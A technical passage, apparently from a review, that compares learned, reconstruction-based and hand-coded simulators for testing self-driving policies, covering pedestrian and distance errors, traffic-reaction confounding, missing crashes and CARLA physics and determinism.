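Pedestrians are a common weak point. In *WorldLens*, a classifier rated how much each cropped figure looked like a real pedestrian. Its average confidence was between 49 and 57 per cent for five of the six simulators and 77 per cent for DreamForge, against a maximum of 97. For vehicles, the simulators reached 24 to 34 per cent, against a maximum of 56. *DriveLaW* shows examples from another simulator, Epona, in which pedestrians become almost unrecognisable and a yellow van turns into a different object. These examples were chosen to show the advantage of *DriveLaW*'s own system, so they show that such faults occur but not how often.

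*DriveLaW* counters the blur and ghost images caused by fast motion while it generates the video. Before each denoising step, it makes a provisional picture, finds the areas with sharp edges and adds a little noise to the latent there. The network then has to redraw those details instead of smoothing them over. In the published frames, this restores lane markings and the outlines of vehicles.

Distances in a generated video can be wrong even when every object looks right. Liang and colleagues built 3D models from generated and recorded videos of the same scenes and compared the depths of selected regions. The average difference ranged from 7 per cent for DriveDreamer-2 to 12 per cent for MagicDrive, though some of it may come from errors in the 3D models.

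There is much less evidence on traffic lights and signs. *WorldLens* has 24 measures, but none of the automatic ones checks whether a red light stays red, and NVIDIA's detectors cover only vehicles and lane lines. In NVIDIA's published example of the drawing that guides its simulator, signs and signals are plain grey, so the colour of a light would have to come from earlier frames or the text description. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* says the simulator preserves traffic lights and signs, but gives no score for either. The best evidence on signs is indirect. The ZYT team found that its fast decoder made text less legible.

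### Tests of physical consistency

Several recent benchmarks test movement because picture quality is a poor measure of it. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, NVIDIA's simulator had the second-lowest FVD of the 12 models, 233.8, but ranked tenth for vehicle dynamics. DrivingWorld ranked first for vehicle dynamics with an FVD of 506.9. The comparison puts NVIDIA's simulator at a disadvantage because it received a first frame and a written description instead of its usual detailed drawing.

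Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *DrivingGen*, argue that general video scores overlook aspects of the picture that matter for safety. Their benchmark adds measures of how steady the video and the car's movement are. However, steadier movement is not always more realistic. When Wang and colleagues applied these measures, the video model SkyReels-V2 scored 0.513 for steady movement, higher than the original video's 0.447. A third of the manoeuvres in the dataset they used are emergency stops, in which a car should not move smoothly.

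*A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (2026) tests generated collisions. It estimates real sizes and speeds from single-camera video, then checks whether momentum is conserved, energy is lost as it should be and the vehicles keep their structure. For example, if a car at 10 metres per second hits a stationary car of equal mass and the two lock together, they must move off at 5 metres per second. A video in which both move off at 8 metres per second violates conservation of momentum, even if the crash looks realistic.

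*Toward Physically Consistent Driving Video World Models under Challenging Trajectories* (2026) uses a vision-language model, trained to match human preferences, to judge realism. This method works for any kind of scene, but such a model is better suited to spotting a car that passes through a wall than one that brakes slightly too hard.

### A lead car drawn 10 per cent too far away

Suppose a simulator's traffic-tracking program records a stationary car 30 metres ahead, but the generated video shows it at 33. In a frame 1,280 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a car 1.8 metres wide would cover about 60 pixels instead of about 67. The pixel error and LPIPS hardly change, because the car fills a small part of the frame. FVD may not change at all, since real video contains plenty of cars at 33 metres. NVIDIA's main vehicle score is designed to allow distance errors up to a set limit,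 because distance is hard to estimate from camera images. Only the version of that score weighted by distance error would fall.

A policy travelling at 20 metres per second would brake at 6.1 metres per second squared, which stops the car in 33 metres. After 30 metres it would hit the other car at about 6 metres per second (22 kilometres per hour), and the test would record a collision that the simulator caused. A policy that keeps re-estimating the distance can brake harder towards the end and avoid most of the impact, but one already braking at the limit of its tyres cannot.

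In training, the same fault has the opposite effect. The simulator penalises the policy for collisions with the car at its true position, so the policy learns that a car 60 pixels wide is 30 metres away. On a real road, a car that wide in the image is 33 metres away, so the policy stops three metres early. Training in a simulator that draws cars too close is more dangerous, because the policy learns to brake too late.

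## How other road users react, and rare events

A driving policy controls only the ego vehicle, so a closed-loop simulator needs another way to determine how the rest of the traffic moves. In some simulators, the other cars follow their recorded paths. In others, a separate traffic model moves a box for each road user, and the network renders a realistic vehicle over the box. A simulator that receives only past frames and the ego vehicle's action has to generate everyone else's movements itself.

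### One lane change in three simulators

In a logged drive, the human driver stayed in lane and another car drove past at a steady 20 metres per second. Suppose the ego vehicle, travelling at 15 metres per second, instead moves into that car's lane 10 metres ahead of it.

With replayed paths, the other car keeps that speed, closes the gap at 5 metres per second and hits the ego vehicle two seconds later. *CausalDrive* (Yan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls such false collisions the "ghost effect".

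With a traffic model, the other car can respond. If it begins to brake one second after the lane change, five metres of the gap remain, and braking at 2.5 metres per second squared is enough to avoid a collision. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, the traffic model has to fix its paths for a whole chunk in advance, just as the policy does. With four cameras, this can delay the response by another 533 milliseconds, which leaves only 2.3 metres and requires braking at 5.4 metres per second squared.

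When the network generates the traffic itself, the speed and steering inputs contain no information about how another car will respond to the ego vehicle. The video may show that car braking, crashing or vanishing. With a single front camera, the car is out of view once it is behind the ego vehicle, so the simulator does not have to generate its response.

Painting cars over boxes is difficult because each car has to move with its box. In *Point as Skeleton*, Wong, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that generators without information about upcoming movement often drew slow or partly hidden cars as standing still. Their generator therefore receives a forecast of the boxes for the next few steps. It discards everything it computed from the forecast afterward, because the policy may change its plan. The other cars can follow either their recorded paths or a simple formula for keeping a distance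 from the car ahead. In the published tests they followed their recorded paths, so the results cover the generated images but not how other cars react.

The simulator in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* can also take boxes as input. In 158 scenes, another program moved a vehicle or pedestrian into the ego vehicle's path. Generated vehicles covered about 96 per cent of the prescribed sideways distance, and generated pedestrians about 84 per cent. A policy would therefore see a pedestrian less far into the road than the position recorded in the simulator.

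### Traffic models trained to control every car

A traffic model can be a neural network trained on recorded paths. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure that can occur when such a model has learned to move all the cars at once. In its example, the model drives the ego vehicle through a junction without slowing, and the car behind follows. When the ego vehicle instead repeats its recorded path and stops for a yellow light, the car behind keeps going and hits it. A policy trained in this simulation would learn not to stop at yellow lights.

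Schofield and colleagues measured how common this is on about 4,400 recorded scenes. They ran each scene twice, once with the model moving every car and once with the ego vehicle following its recorded path. They counted a scene as confused if the second run's realism score was more than 0.05 lower than the first's. The score combines nine measures, including speed, collisions and distance to the nearest object.

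| Traffic model | Realism score (higher is better) | Confused scenes |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| TrafficBots V1.5 with control dropout | 0.655 | 7.2% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

GUMP has a better realism score than TrafficBots but becomes confused twice as often, so a good score in the usual test does not guarantee sensible reactions to an outside driver. Schofield and colleagues attribute the difference to training. GUMP and TrafficBots learn from their own rollouts, in which they control every car and can keep the cars out of each other's way, while SMART learns from recorded movements.

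Control dropout prevents this arrangement. During training, each car has a 10 per cent chance of following its recorded path whatever the model predicts, so the model has to fit the other cars around it. This more than halves the confusion rate but slightly reduces realism.

The standard test also leaves out some road users that affect the ego vehicle's behaviour. When Schofield and colleagues included them all, the confusion rate of TrafficBots without dropout rose to 24.8 per cent. Even this test used the paths of competent human drivers, and a half-trained policy will cut in where they would not.

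### Why cutting in can appear to make others yield

*Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) trained a model to predict how another driver's path changes with the ego vehicle's action. Learned video simulators must predict the same effect in video frames. This is difficult because human drivers choose their actions partly based on what they expect others to do.

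Take 100 moments at which a driver would like to change lanes in front of another car. In half of them, the other driver is willing to make room. The human can usually tell, and mostly cuts in when it is safe:

| Other driver | Moments | Human cuts in | Other driver yields after the cut-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to make room | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Unwilling | 50 | 5 | 0 |

In the log, the other driver yields in 45 of 50 cut-ins. A network trained on this log can learn that cutting in succeeds 90 per cent of the time, but a policy that cuts in at all 100 moments succeeds only 50 times. The other driver's willingness to yield is a confounder, a hidden factor that influences both whether the driver cuts in and whether the cut-in succeeds.

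Write *w* for the other driver's willingness, *H* for the frames so far, *a* for the action and *Y* for what happens next. Training on logs teaches the network

*p*(*Y* | *H*, *a*) = Σ *p*(*Y* | *w*, *H*, *a*) × *p*(*w* | *H*, *a*)

where the sum runs over the possible values of *w*. A simulator should use *p*(*w* | *H*) as the last factor, because a policy's decision to cut in does not make the other driver any more willing beforehand. In the example, *p*(*w* | *H*, *a*) is 0.9 for a willing driver and *p*(*w* | *H*) is 0.5.

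Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* that the two agree when the recorded action reveals nothing about the situation that the earlier frames do not already show. If the frames show the other car slowing down, the network can use them to distinguish a driver who is willing to yield from one who is not. The two can disagree when the human driver noticed something that is missing from the network's input. A front camera does not record what the driver sees in the mirrors. A simulator that uses less than a second of video has no access to a gesture made two seconds ago, and the compressor may have removed a distant indicator light.

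More cameras and a longer memory should therefore reduce the problem. Another remedy is to train on driving in which the actions don't depend on other drivers' intentions. The random steering data that *ReSim* took from CARLA meets this condition, but the other cars there follow hand-written rules, so the network learns how cars controlled by those rules react.

Planning can add further optimism. If one network jointly predicts the actions of the ego vehicle and other road users, a planner that picks the most favourable prediction also picks the most helpful behaviour from everyone else. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) learns separate models for the driver's choices and for how the surroundings respond. This keeps the planner from choosing other people's behaviour, but a response model trained on the same logs can still overestimate how often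 other road users yield.

Yan and colleagues make the hidden factor, how people behave, an input to their simulator. It receives a text description of that behaviour along with the first frame and the ego vehicle's path. In one example, the ego vehicle edges into a junction twice along the same path, and the other cars give way under one description and rush through under another. A tester can then try a policy against both, though the description applies to the whole scene and cannot direct a particular car. It also does not show how often real drivers would do either.

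Measuring the bias directly would require drivers to cut in at random moments on real roads, which would be dangerous. There is better evidence on a related optimistic bias, the simulators' tendency to leave out crashes.

### Crashes missing from generated video

Driving logs contain few crashes because the drivers who record them usually avoid collisions. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tests how this affects simulators, using 100 dashcam videos that all end in a collision involving the ego vehicle. Each simulator received a frame from shortly before the crash and the ego vehicle's recorded path, but not the paths of other road users. Starting half a second before impact, Vista generated the collision in 9 per cent of scenes and GEM in 12 per cent.

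In nearly two thirds of the scenes, these simulators avoided the crash because either the ego vehicle left its specified path or the gap between the vehicles stopped closing, for instance because the car ahead sped up to match. In other scenes, the other road user swerved, braked or faded from view. The most common fault was that the ego vehicle left its path, so much of the simulators' apparent bias towards safe outcomes comes from not following the action input accurately, rather than from other road users giving way too readily.

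The paper's own simulator, trained on both routine driving and real accident videos, generated 86 per cent of the collisions. It also generated a collision in 4 of 50 routine dashcam clips, compared with 1 of 50 each for Vista and GEM, a difference of only three clips. The accident videos for training and testing came from the same collection, which gave this simulator an advantage over the other two.

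A test with a real van used footage from outside that collection. In six trials, a pedestrian dummy on a cart crossed the van's path, and a scoring program chose between driving on and braking by comparing generated videos of each. Once the dummy had started to cross, the program always chose braking with the corrected simulator, but only 30 per cent of the time with Vista. In a published example, Vista kept the dummy at a constant distance while the van drove towards it. With the corrected simulator, the program chose braking unnecessarily in 3 of 30 frames from before the dummy moved, each time in the last frame before it did.

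A simulator can also omit an event when its input contains no sign of it. Developers often want to know how a recorded incident would have gone if the car had braked earlier. Zhang and colleagues note that the usual method gives the simulator the frames before the incident and the new action, but not the rest of the recording. The simulator then generates a plausible future in which the incident may never happen.

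Zhang and colleagues tested this in CARLA, which can rerun the same scene with a different ego path to produce the correct answer. In one example, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle, but Vista removed that vehicle from the scene and DrivingWorld left it in its original lane. Each video was scored from 0 (matching a run without the event) to 1 (matching the correct run). Over 186 cases, Vista scored 0.38 and DrivingWorld 0.31.

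Their remedy estimates the depth of each pixel in the recorded frames, shifts the pixels to match where the camera would have been, and uses the simulator to fill in the rest. This raised the scores to 0.70 and 0.67 without retraining. The method assumes that other drivers move as they did in the recording, so it works only for about the first second after the action changes, before they have had time to react.

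### BirdDreams

*BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator from NVIDIA and the Korean university KAIST that generates the reactions of other cars. The simulator starts from a single front-camera image and needs no map or boxes. Alongside the camera video, it generates a simple overhead video of the road that shows each vehicle as a small block, red at the front and blue at the rear.

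In a camera picture, cars hide one another, and a shift of ten pixels means a different distance for a near car than for a far one. The drawing avoids both problems, and one pixel always represents 14 centimetres. It covers a square about 69 metres on each side, centred on the ego vehicle, so it includes about 35 metres behind the vehicle that the front camera doesn't show.

Two networks, one for each video, exchange information through attention at every layer. The camera network can use the positions in the drawing, while the drawing network can use details such as the colour of a traffic light. Seo and colleagues trained them on about 670 hours of driving, with drawings made from annotated maps and vehicle positions.

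The drawing also serves as the steering input. Before each chunk, a program shifts and rotates the latest drawing along the ego vehicle's path to show how it would look if nobody else moved. The networks then add the movements of the other cars. On recorded paths, the average position error was 3.83 metres on NVIDIA's dataset, compared with 5.88 metres for a version of *NVIDIA OmniDreams* that also received the path but had no overhead drawing.

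To test how other road users react, Seo and colleagues gave the simulator paths for the ego vehicle that differ from the log. In one example, the ego vehicle cuts into a lane and the car now behind it slows down. In another, a crossing car stops as the ego vehicle drives on. Two runs with the same start and path but different random numbers can differ in whether a collision occurs.

To test this more broadly, they asked 25 people to compare pairs of videos and say in which one the surrounding vehicles behaved more realistically. The competitor was *NVIDIA OmniDreams* retrained without boxes for other vehicles, and both simulators received the same map. In 375 comparisons, people preferred BirdDreams in 57 per cent and its competitor in 24 per cent, with 19 per cent undecided. They also marked what was wrong with the video they had rejected:

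| Fault, as a share of all comparisons | *NVIDIA OmniDreams* variant | BirdDreams |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible motion, such as sliding or vanishing | 27% | 9% |
| Unnatural driving, such as driving against traffic | 24% | 6% |
| No appropriate reaction | 19% | 11% |

The improvement is smallest for reactions. People rejected far fewer videos from BirdDreams than from the competitor, but they cited a missing reaction in nearly half of the BirdDreams rejections, compared with a third of the competitor's. The overhead drawing seems to help more with keeping cars solid and in their lanes than with making them react.

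The study also measured what looks realistic, and a driver who always brakes for the ego vehicle may look natural. BirdDreams learns from ordinary logs, so it may overestimate how readily people yield. Its training drawings include cars behind the ego vehicle, which should remove some of the hidden information, but in use the simulator has to make up any car that the first camera image does not show.

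### Tornadoes, elephants and wrong-way drivers

In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates both camera and lidar data. Because it builds on the general model Genie 3, it can show things that Waymo's cars have never recorded. The published examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, an elephant, a lion, and a tumbleweed the size of a car. In another example, Waymo's driving software evades a vehicle driving the wrong way. That simulation begins with a real event and continues with generated data.

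An engineer can change the scene through driving inputs, a text prompt, or a layout that sets the road, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users. Waymo also describes testing whether its software could safely have kept going in situations where it had yielded. The answer depends on what the other driver would have done, and confounding distorts this kind of prediction the most. Waymo's announcement gives only examples, with no error rates for these reactions or for the rare events.

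Adding an animal to a simulator that relies on boxes to mark moving objects takes extra work. If an engineer edits an elephant into the first frame of *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, the accompanying drawing has no box for it. Because the simulator has learned that every moving object has a box, this mismatch often causes visual faults and inconsistent movement.

NVIDIA therefore trained another version while randomly removing the boxes of moving objects and keeping those of parked cars. The network had to predict from earlier frames where an object without a box was going. In the published examples, inserted objects move plausibly through the scene, but NVIDIA gives no measurements. Because the animal has no box, a program that detects collisions by comparing boxes would not detect the ego vehicle driving through it.

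Such videos are weak evidence of how a rare event unfolds. General video can teach a network what an elephant looks like and how it walks, but probably includes very few elephants facing an oncoming car. The generated elephant may step aside, stop or charge because of footage from quite different situations. In a real tornado, the wind would push the car sideways, but the simulated camera would move with it only if the vehicle model included wind. Accident videos are a better basis because they show real collisions, and researchers can compare the generated outcome with the recorded one.

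Generated events can't be used to estimate how often such events happen on real roads, because someone requested them or chose the training data. For example, about 40 per cent of the clips collected for the simulator in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* show crashes.

A developer who wants to estimate risk needs the frequency of rare events from another source. Suppose a policy fails in 20 of 1,000 generated encounters with wrong-way drivers, and road records show one such encounter per 10 million miles. The estimated rate is then one failure per 500 million miles. If real wrong-way drivers swerve less readily than generated ones and the policy fails twice as often, the true rate is one per 250 million miles.

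## Hand-coded, reconstructed and learned simulators compared

In a hand-coded simulator, a wrong-way driver swerves because a programmer wrote a rule for it. A reconstruction-based simulator can replay a wrong-way driver that a camera car recorded, but its images get worse as the ego vehicle moves away from the camera car's path. A learned simulator derives the driver's behaviour from training video, and nobody can look up why the driver swerves.

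### One time step in CARLA

CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, software for making video games. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) describes a server that holds the simulated town and a client that runs the driving policy. At each time step, here a twentieth of a second, the policy sends the server one number each for steering, throttle and brake.

The traffic code then chooses actions for the other cars. According to CARLA's *Traffic Manager*, the program checks for possible collisions by extending a box along each car's upcoming path. It also checks traffic lights, stop signs and priority at junctions. To reach the target speed and position, it uses a PID controller, a standard formula based on the present error, the sum of past errors and the rate at which the error changes. Pedestrians follow a map that favours pavements and crossings over open road, so they mostly stay on the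 pavement but can cross anywhere.

Next, the physics engine moves everything. Whoever adds a vehicle to CARLA has to set its mass, centre of mass, drag, engine torque and gears. Each tyre has its own friction and stiffness. In simplified form, the sideways force on a tyre is

*F* = min(*C*α, μ*N*)

where α is the angle between the direction in which the wheel points and the direction in which it moves, *C* the stiffness, μ the friction coefficient and *N* the load on the wheel. Take a stiffness of 60,000 newtons per radian, a load of 3,700 newtons and a friction coefficient of 0.8. At an angle of 1 degree the force is about 1,050 newtons. At 5 degrees the first term would give 5,240, but friction limits the force to 2,960, so the tyre slides.

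A hand-coded simulator's equations produce realistic handling only if their parameters are realistic. CARLA's default wheel can steer up to 70 degrees, about twice as far as the front wheels of an ordinary car, so users have to enter more accurate values.

The length of the physics step also affects accuracy. A car braking from 20 metres per second at 8 metres per second squared should stop after 25 metres. A program that updates first the speed and then the position stops it after 24.0 metres with updates every tenth of a second, and after 24.9 metres with updates every hundredth. According to CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step*, the simulator by default limits each physics step to a hundredth of a second and allows up to ten per time step, so a time step of a twentieth of a second needs five physics steps.

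If two cars collide, the simplest physics engine finds their new speeds from two equations:

*m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ = *m*₁*v*₁′ + *m*₂*v*₂′

*v*₂′ − *v*₁′ = *e*(*v*₁ − *v*₂)

The first equation keeps the total momentum constant. In the second, *e* is 0 if the cars lock together and 1 if they bounce apart without losing energy. If *e* is 0.2, a 1,500-kilogram car that hits a stationary 1,000-kilogram car at 10 metres per second slows to 5.2, and the other car moves off at 7.2. A tester can check this by hand. But the equations treat both cars as rigid, so nothing crumples, and someone has to choose *e*. The 2017 version of CARLA had no such physics for pedestrians. If a car hit one, the program deleted the pedestrian and placed a new one elsewhere.

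Finally, the engine draws the scene from the camera's new position. It finds the nearest 3D surface at each pixel and computes the colour from the surface's material, the sun and the weather. The engine has the distance and type of every object it draws, so it can output an exact depth map and a map of object types along with the picture.

### What the authors write and what they get in return

For the first version of CARLA, a team of digital artists made 40 buildings, 16 vehicles and 50 pedestrians. The developers laid out the roads and placed houses, plants and traffic signs by hand. The two finished towns had 4.3 kilometres of road in total. The work has continued since, and *release 0.10.0* (2024) added potholes, speed bumps and a realistic camber to the roads of one town, along with 11 remodelled vehicles.

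A hand-coded simulator gives a tester the exact position and bounding box of every moving object, and reports how much of the ego vehicle's footprint is on the pavement or in an oncoming lane. With generated video, a tester often has to estimate the ego vehicle's position from the picture.

Repeatable runs can be hard to achieve. In *On Determinism of Game Engines Used for Simulation-Based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2022) ran the same scenes in CARLA many times and recorded the position of each car and pedestrian. Under some conditions, they strayed up to 59 centimetres from their average paths.

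One cause of such variation is that game engines often adjust the length of a time step to the speed of the computer, which changes results as in the braking example. Another is that the order in which a processor with several cores completes its tasks can vary. The order matters because computers round decimal numbers, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 can differ in the last digit from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3), even though the rounding itself is repeatable.

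Chance and colleagues considered a deviation of up to one centimetre between repeated runs acceptable in town. CARLA stayed within that limit only when the computer ran at no more than 75 per cent of capacity and the simulation stopped at the first vehicle collision. Crashes were therefore among the hardest events to repeat in CARLA, even though it calculates them from hand-written equations.

CARLA's developers have worked to make runs repeatable. CARLA (2020) introduced a mode in which the traffic code repeats its choices if the user supplies the same random seed. *CARLA 0.9.12 Release* (corkyw10, 2021), published three months after Chance and colleagues submitted their paper, describes collisions as fully deterministic under certain conditions. The time step has to be fixed, the server has to wait for the client from the start, and commands should be sent in batches so that none are lost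 under heavy load. Chance and colleagues also give a procedure for measuring the remaining variation on a particular computer, which is a sensible check before relying on a repeated test.

Among other hand-coded simulators, MetaDrive uses graphics made by artists, as CARLA does. Waymax has no realistic camera images and simulates only the movements of road users, in a very large number of drives at once. It suits reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error, but it cannot test a policy that takes in camera frames. Rendering images takes a lot of computation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues stopped one reinforcement-learning run in CARLA after 10 million steps, equivalent to 12 days of driving, because of the computation required, although such methods often use hundreds of millions of steps.

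### Moving the pixels of a recorded frame

Reprojection starts from a recorded frame and a depth map, which gives the estimated distance of every pixel. A program turns each pixel into a point in 3D space and calculates where it would appear from a new camera position. If the camera moves sideways by *t*, a point at distance *Z* moves across the picture by

shift = *f* × *t* / *Z*

Here *f* is the focal length in pixels, about 1,109 for a frame 1,280 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view. Bojarski and colleagues used a cruder version in 2016 that assumed flat ground instead of using a depth map.

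Suppose the corner of a building is 10 metres away, and the street behind it 50 metres away. The building moves farther across the picture than the street, which uncovers an area that the camera never recorded:

| Sideways movement | Shift of building | Shift of street | Width of uncovered gap | Error if the building's distance is estimated as 11 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 55 pixels | 11 pixels | 44 pixels | 5 pixels |
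| 1 m | 111 pixels | 22 pixels | 89 pixels | 10 pixels |
| 4 m | 443 pixels | 89 pixels | 355 pixels | 40 pixels |

After a movement of four metres, the gap covers more than a quarter of the picture. The program can fill part of it from earlier frames but has to invent the rest. The effect of an error in distance also grows in proportion to the movement.

Goff and colleagues trained driving policies with both this method and their learned simulator, and typically kept the camera within four metres of its recorded position. This limit is especially restrictive in the direction of travel. A policy that drives at 18 metres per second where the human drove at 20 is four metres behind after two seconds. Switching to an earlier frame would put the camera in the right place, but would show the other cars where they were earlier.

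Reprojection also moves reflections and headlight beams as if they were painted on the road. On a real wet street, a reflection changes with the camera's position. Goff and colleagues found that this error caused visible faults at night. Other drivers also cannot react to the simulated car, because their pixels come from the recording.

For training, the most troublesome fault is one that a policy can exploit. The picture gets more smeared the farther the camera is from the human driver's path, and the smears differ between left and right. A policy can learn to steer back when it detects a certain kind of smear, without using the lane markings. It would then do well in the simulator but badly on a real road, where there are no smears. Goff and colleagues observed this behavior. It can occur even when the image error is low, because faint smears can still reveal the direction of the shift.

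### Building a street from coloured blobs

Reprojection reuses recorded frames, while Gaussian splatting combines many frames into one 3D model. The model consists of a very large number of soft-edged blobs, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity. To draw a pixel, the program sorts the blobs along the line of sight from near to far and mixes their colours:

colour = *c*₁α₁ + *c*₂α₂(1 − α₁) + *c*₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …

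Here *c* is a blob's colour and α is its opacity at that pixel. If a dark blob (*c* = 0.2, α = 0.6) lies in front of a bright, fully opaque one (*c* = 0.8, α = 1), the pixel's value is 0.6 × 0.2 + (1 − 0.6) × 0.8 = 0.44.

To build the model, a program draws the scene from the recorded camera positions, compares the results with the recorded frames and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference. Each moving car has its own blobs, which the simulator can shift as a group. People are harder to model because their arms and legs move separately. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* lists pedestrians and windscreen wipers as continuing problems for reconstruction.

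The program adjusts the blobs only to match the recorded frames, so the scene may look wrong from other positions. If the cameras recorded a wall from nearly the same direction each time, a small blob close by and a larger one farther away look nearly the same in those frames, and the program may produce either. The error isn't noticeable from the recorded path, but from three metres to the side, the misplaced blobs hang in the air away from the wall. Surfaces that no camera recorded, such as the far side of a parked van, show up as holes or blurred patches.

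NeRF, the main alternative to splatting, uses a neural network to store colour and density throughout the scene. It has the same weakness because it learns from the same limited set of views. Recording the street again from another lane would help more than switching methods.

### NVIDIA's test of realism by distance

NVIDIA measured this weakness by comparing its learned simulator, described in *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, with NuRec, its reconstruction-based simulator that uses Gaussian splatting. Driving policies first drove in closed loop in both simulators. NVIDIA then replayed each path they had taken in both simulators, so that neither had an advantage from easier routes. It grouped the four-camera clips by their average distance from the recorded path and calculated each group's FVD against recorded video.

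Close to the recorded path, the two simulators scored similarly. Farther away, NuRec's FVD rose rapidly while the learned simulator's stayed much more stable. Waymo reports the same pattern for its own system and shows Gaussian splats breaking down on a route that differs too much from the original, but gives no measurements. Both companies were presenting a new learned simulator, though NVIDIA had less reason than a competitor to make NuRec look bad.

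FVD compares the generated clips with video from the recorded paths, which contains few views from the edge of the road, so even perfect images from there might score worse. That applies equally to both simulators and cannot explain why NuRec declined so much faster. More importantly, FVD does not check whether a clip shows the right street. Far from the recorded path, NuRec's images are damaged but still show the real place, while the learned simulator's clean images may include a house that isn't there. A tester who wants to know whether a car could have got past a particular parked lorry may therefore be better off with NuRec.

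Comparing each simulator's output with a second recording would be more conclusive. Two cars could drive through the same street in neighbouring lanes, one behind the other. Each simulator would generate the second car's view from the first car's recording, and a tester could check each sign, kerb and parked car against the second car's recording.

### The three kinds side by side

The table covers typical systems. Its entries for the learned simulator mostly describe designs like NVIDIA's, in which a separate program supplies the road layout and the positions of other vehicles.

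| | Hand-coded | Reconstruction-based | Learned | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image realism | Often differs from camera images | Good near the recorded path, poor far from it | Similar near the path, more stable far from it | Wong and colleagues; *NVIDIA OmniDreams* |
| Truth about the scene | Exact position of every object | A real street, with gaps where no camera looked | Picture may differ from the stored positions | Dosovitskiy and colleagues; *NVIDIA OmniDreams*; Wong and colleagues |
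| Repeatability | High with the right settings, otherwise errors of up to 59 cm | The same 3D model can supply a view again and again | Starts from random noise, and each frame depends on earlier ones | corkyw10; Chance and colleagues; Wong and colleagues; *NVIDIA OmniDreams* |
| Physics | Written equations for tyres, bodies and crashes | Needs a separate vehicle model | Needs a separate vehicle model; other movement partly learned from video | corkyw10; Goff and colleagues; *NVIDIA OmniDreams* |
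| Reacting traffic | Follows written rules | Replays the recording unless a traffic model moves the cars | Comes from a traffic model or from the network itself | CARLA; Goff and colleagues; *NVIDIA OmniDreams* |
| Range of scenes | What artists and programmers have made | Recorded streets, with some changes to traffic | Very wide, including events no test car has met | Dosovitskiy and colleagues; *NVIDIA OmniDreams*; Waymo |
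| Labour | Manual modelling of towns, vehicles and rules | A multi-camera recording and a new 3D model for each scene | A large training effort, then one image and a map with boxes per scene | Dosovitskiy and colleagues; *NVIDIA OmniDreams* |
| Computing cost | Too high for very long training runs in 2017; much lower without images | Much lower than for a learned simulator once the model exists | Highest of the three | Dosovitskiy and colleagues; *NVIDIA OmniDreams* |
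| Finding the cause of a failure | Easiest, if the run repeats exactly | A tester can redraw one moment and compare it with the recording | Hard, because a fault may have begun many frames earlier | Chance and colleagues; Wong and colleagues; *NVIDIA OmniDreams* |

The entry on CARLA's image realism has the weakest support. Wong and colleagues state that CARLA's images can differ from real camera data but do not measure the difference. Comparing CARLA's towns with Boston or Singapore would not be a fair measurement, because the images would differ in their buildings as well as their realism. A fair comparison would require rebuilding a real street in CARLA with every car in its recorded place.

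A learned simulator can redraw a recorded drive, which makes it easier to compare how a driving network performs on real and simulated video. Wong and colleagues ran the driving network UniAD on real nuScenes video and on generated versions of it. UniAD's object detection score was 38.0 on the real video, 25.6 on video from their own simulator and 16.1 on images from another, DriveArena. Video from a learned simulator can look more realistic to a person than CARLA's and still cause a detector to miss many objects. Without the same test on a real street rebuilt in CARLA, it remains unclear which kind of simulator reduces detection accuracy more.

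### The case for hand-coded simulators

The best argument for hand-coded simulators is that an engineer can change one thing and keep everything else the same. Suppose a driving policy hits a pedestrian in a simulated drive. In a properly configured hand-coded simulator, the engineer can repeat that drive, inspect every speed and distance, correct the policy and run the same scene again. A learned simulator may generate a different pedestrian the second time, so if the policy avoids a collision, the engineer cannot be sure that the correction was the reason.

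Researchers who study learned simulators also rely on this control. The *VehDyn* clips that differ only in road grip, the reruns by Zhang and colleagues and the crashes in *ReSim*'s training data all came from CARLA, and ordinary driving logs could not have replaced them.

A simulator can give exact results for a simplified world that are wrong for the real one. Chance and colleagues distinguish precision, getting the same result each time, from accuracy, getting a result close to reality. A simulator that makes every cyclist ride in a straight line is perfectly precise, but a policy that passes its tests may still hit a cyclist who wobbles. Goff and colleagues likewise criticise hand-written simulators for their limited range of traffic behaviour and scenes.

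CARLA's history supports this criticism. *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) shows that the project added left-hand traffic, which Britain, India and Japan use, only in 2025. The same release added a wheelchair model, partly so that detection networks would stop mistaking wheelchair users for cyclists. Developers have to think of a missing case before they can add it, while a camera car records any wheelchair users it passes, even if nobody planned for them.

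The best choice of simulator depends on what is being tested. CARLA is better for testing whether a policy brakes hard enough once it has the right distance, because the brakes and tyres matter and the image hardly matters. It can use CarSim for more accurate vehicle physics. It can also use Chrono, but a Chrono vehicle reverts to CARLA's own physics after a collision. Having the exact position of a clean, computer-drawn lorry helps little when testing whether the policy recognises a dirty lorry at dusk.

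### Code that keeps the scene while a network paints it

Hybrid simulators are designed to combine exact positions with realistic pictures. In NVIDIA's closed-loop system, an open-source program called AlpaSim moves the vehicles and gets camera frames from a separate program. NuRec originally supplied those frames, but NVIDIA replaced it with its learned simulator, which receives the drawing of lanes and boxes described earlier. Testers can still detect collisions from AlpaSim's stored positions.

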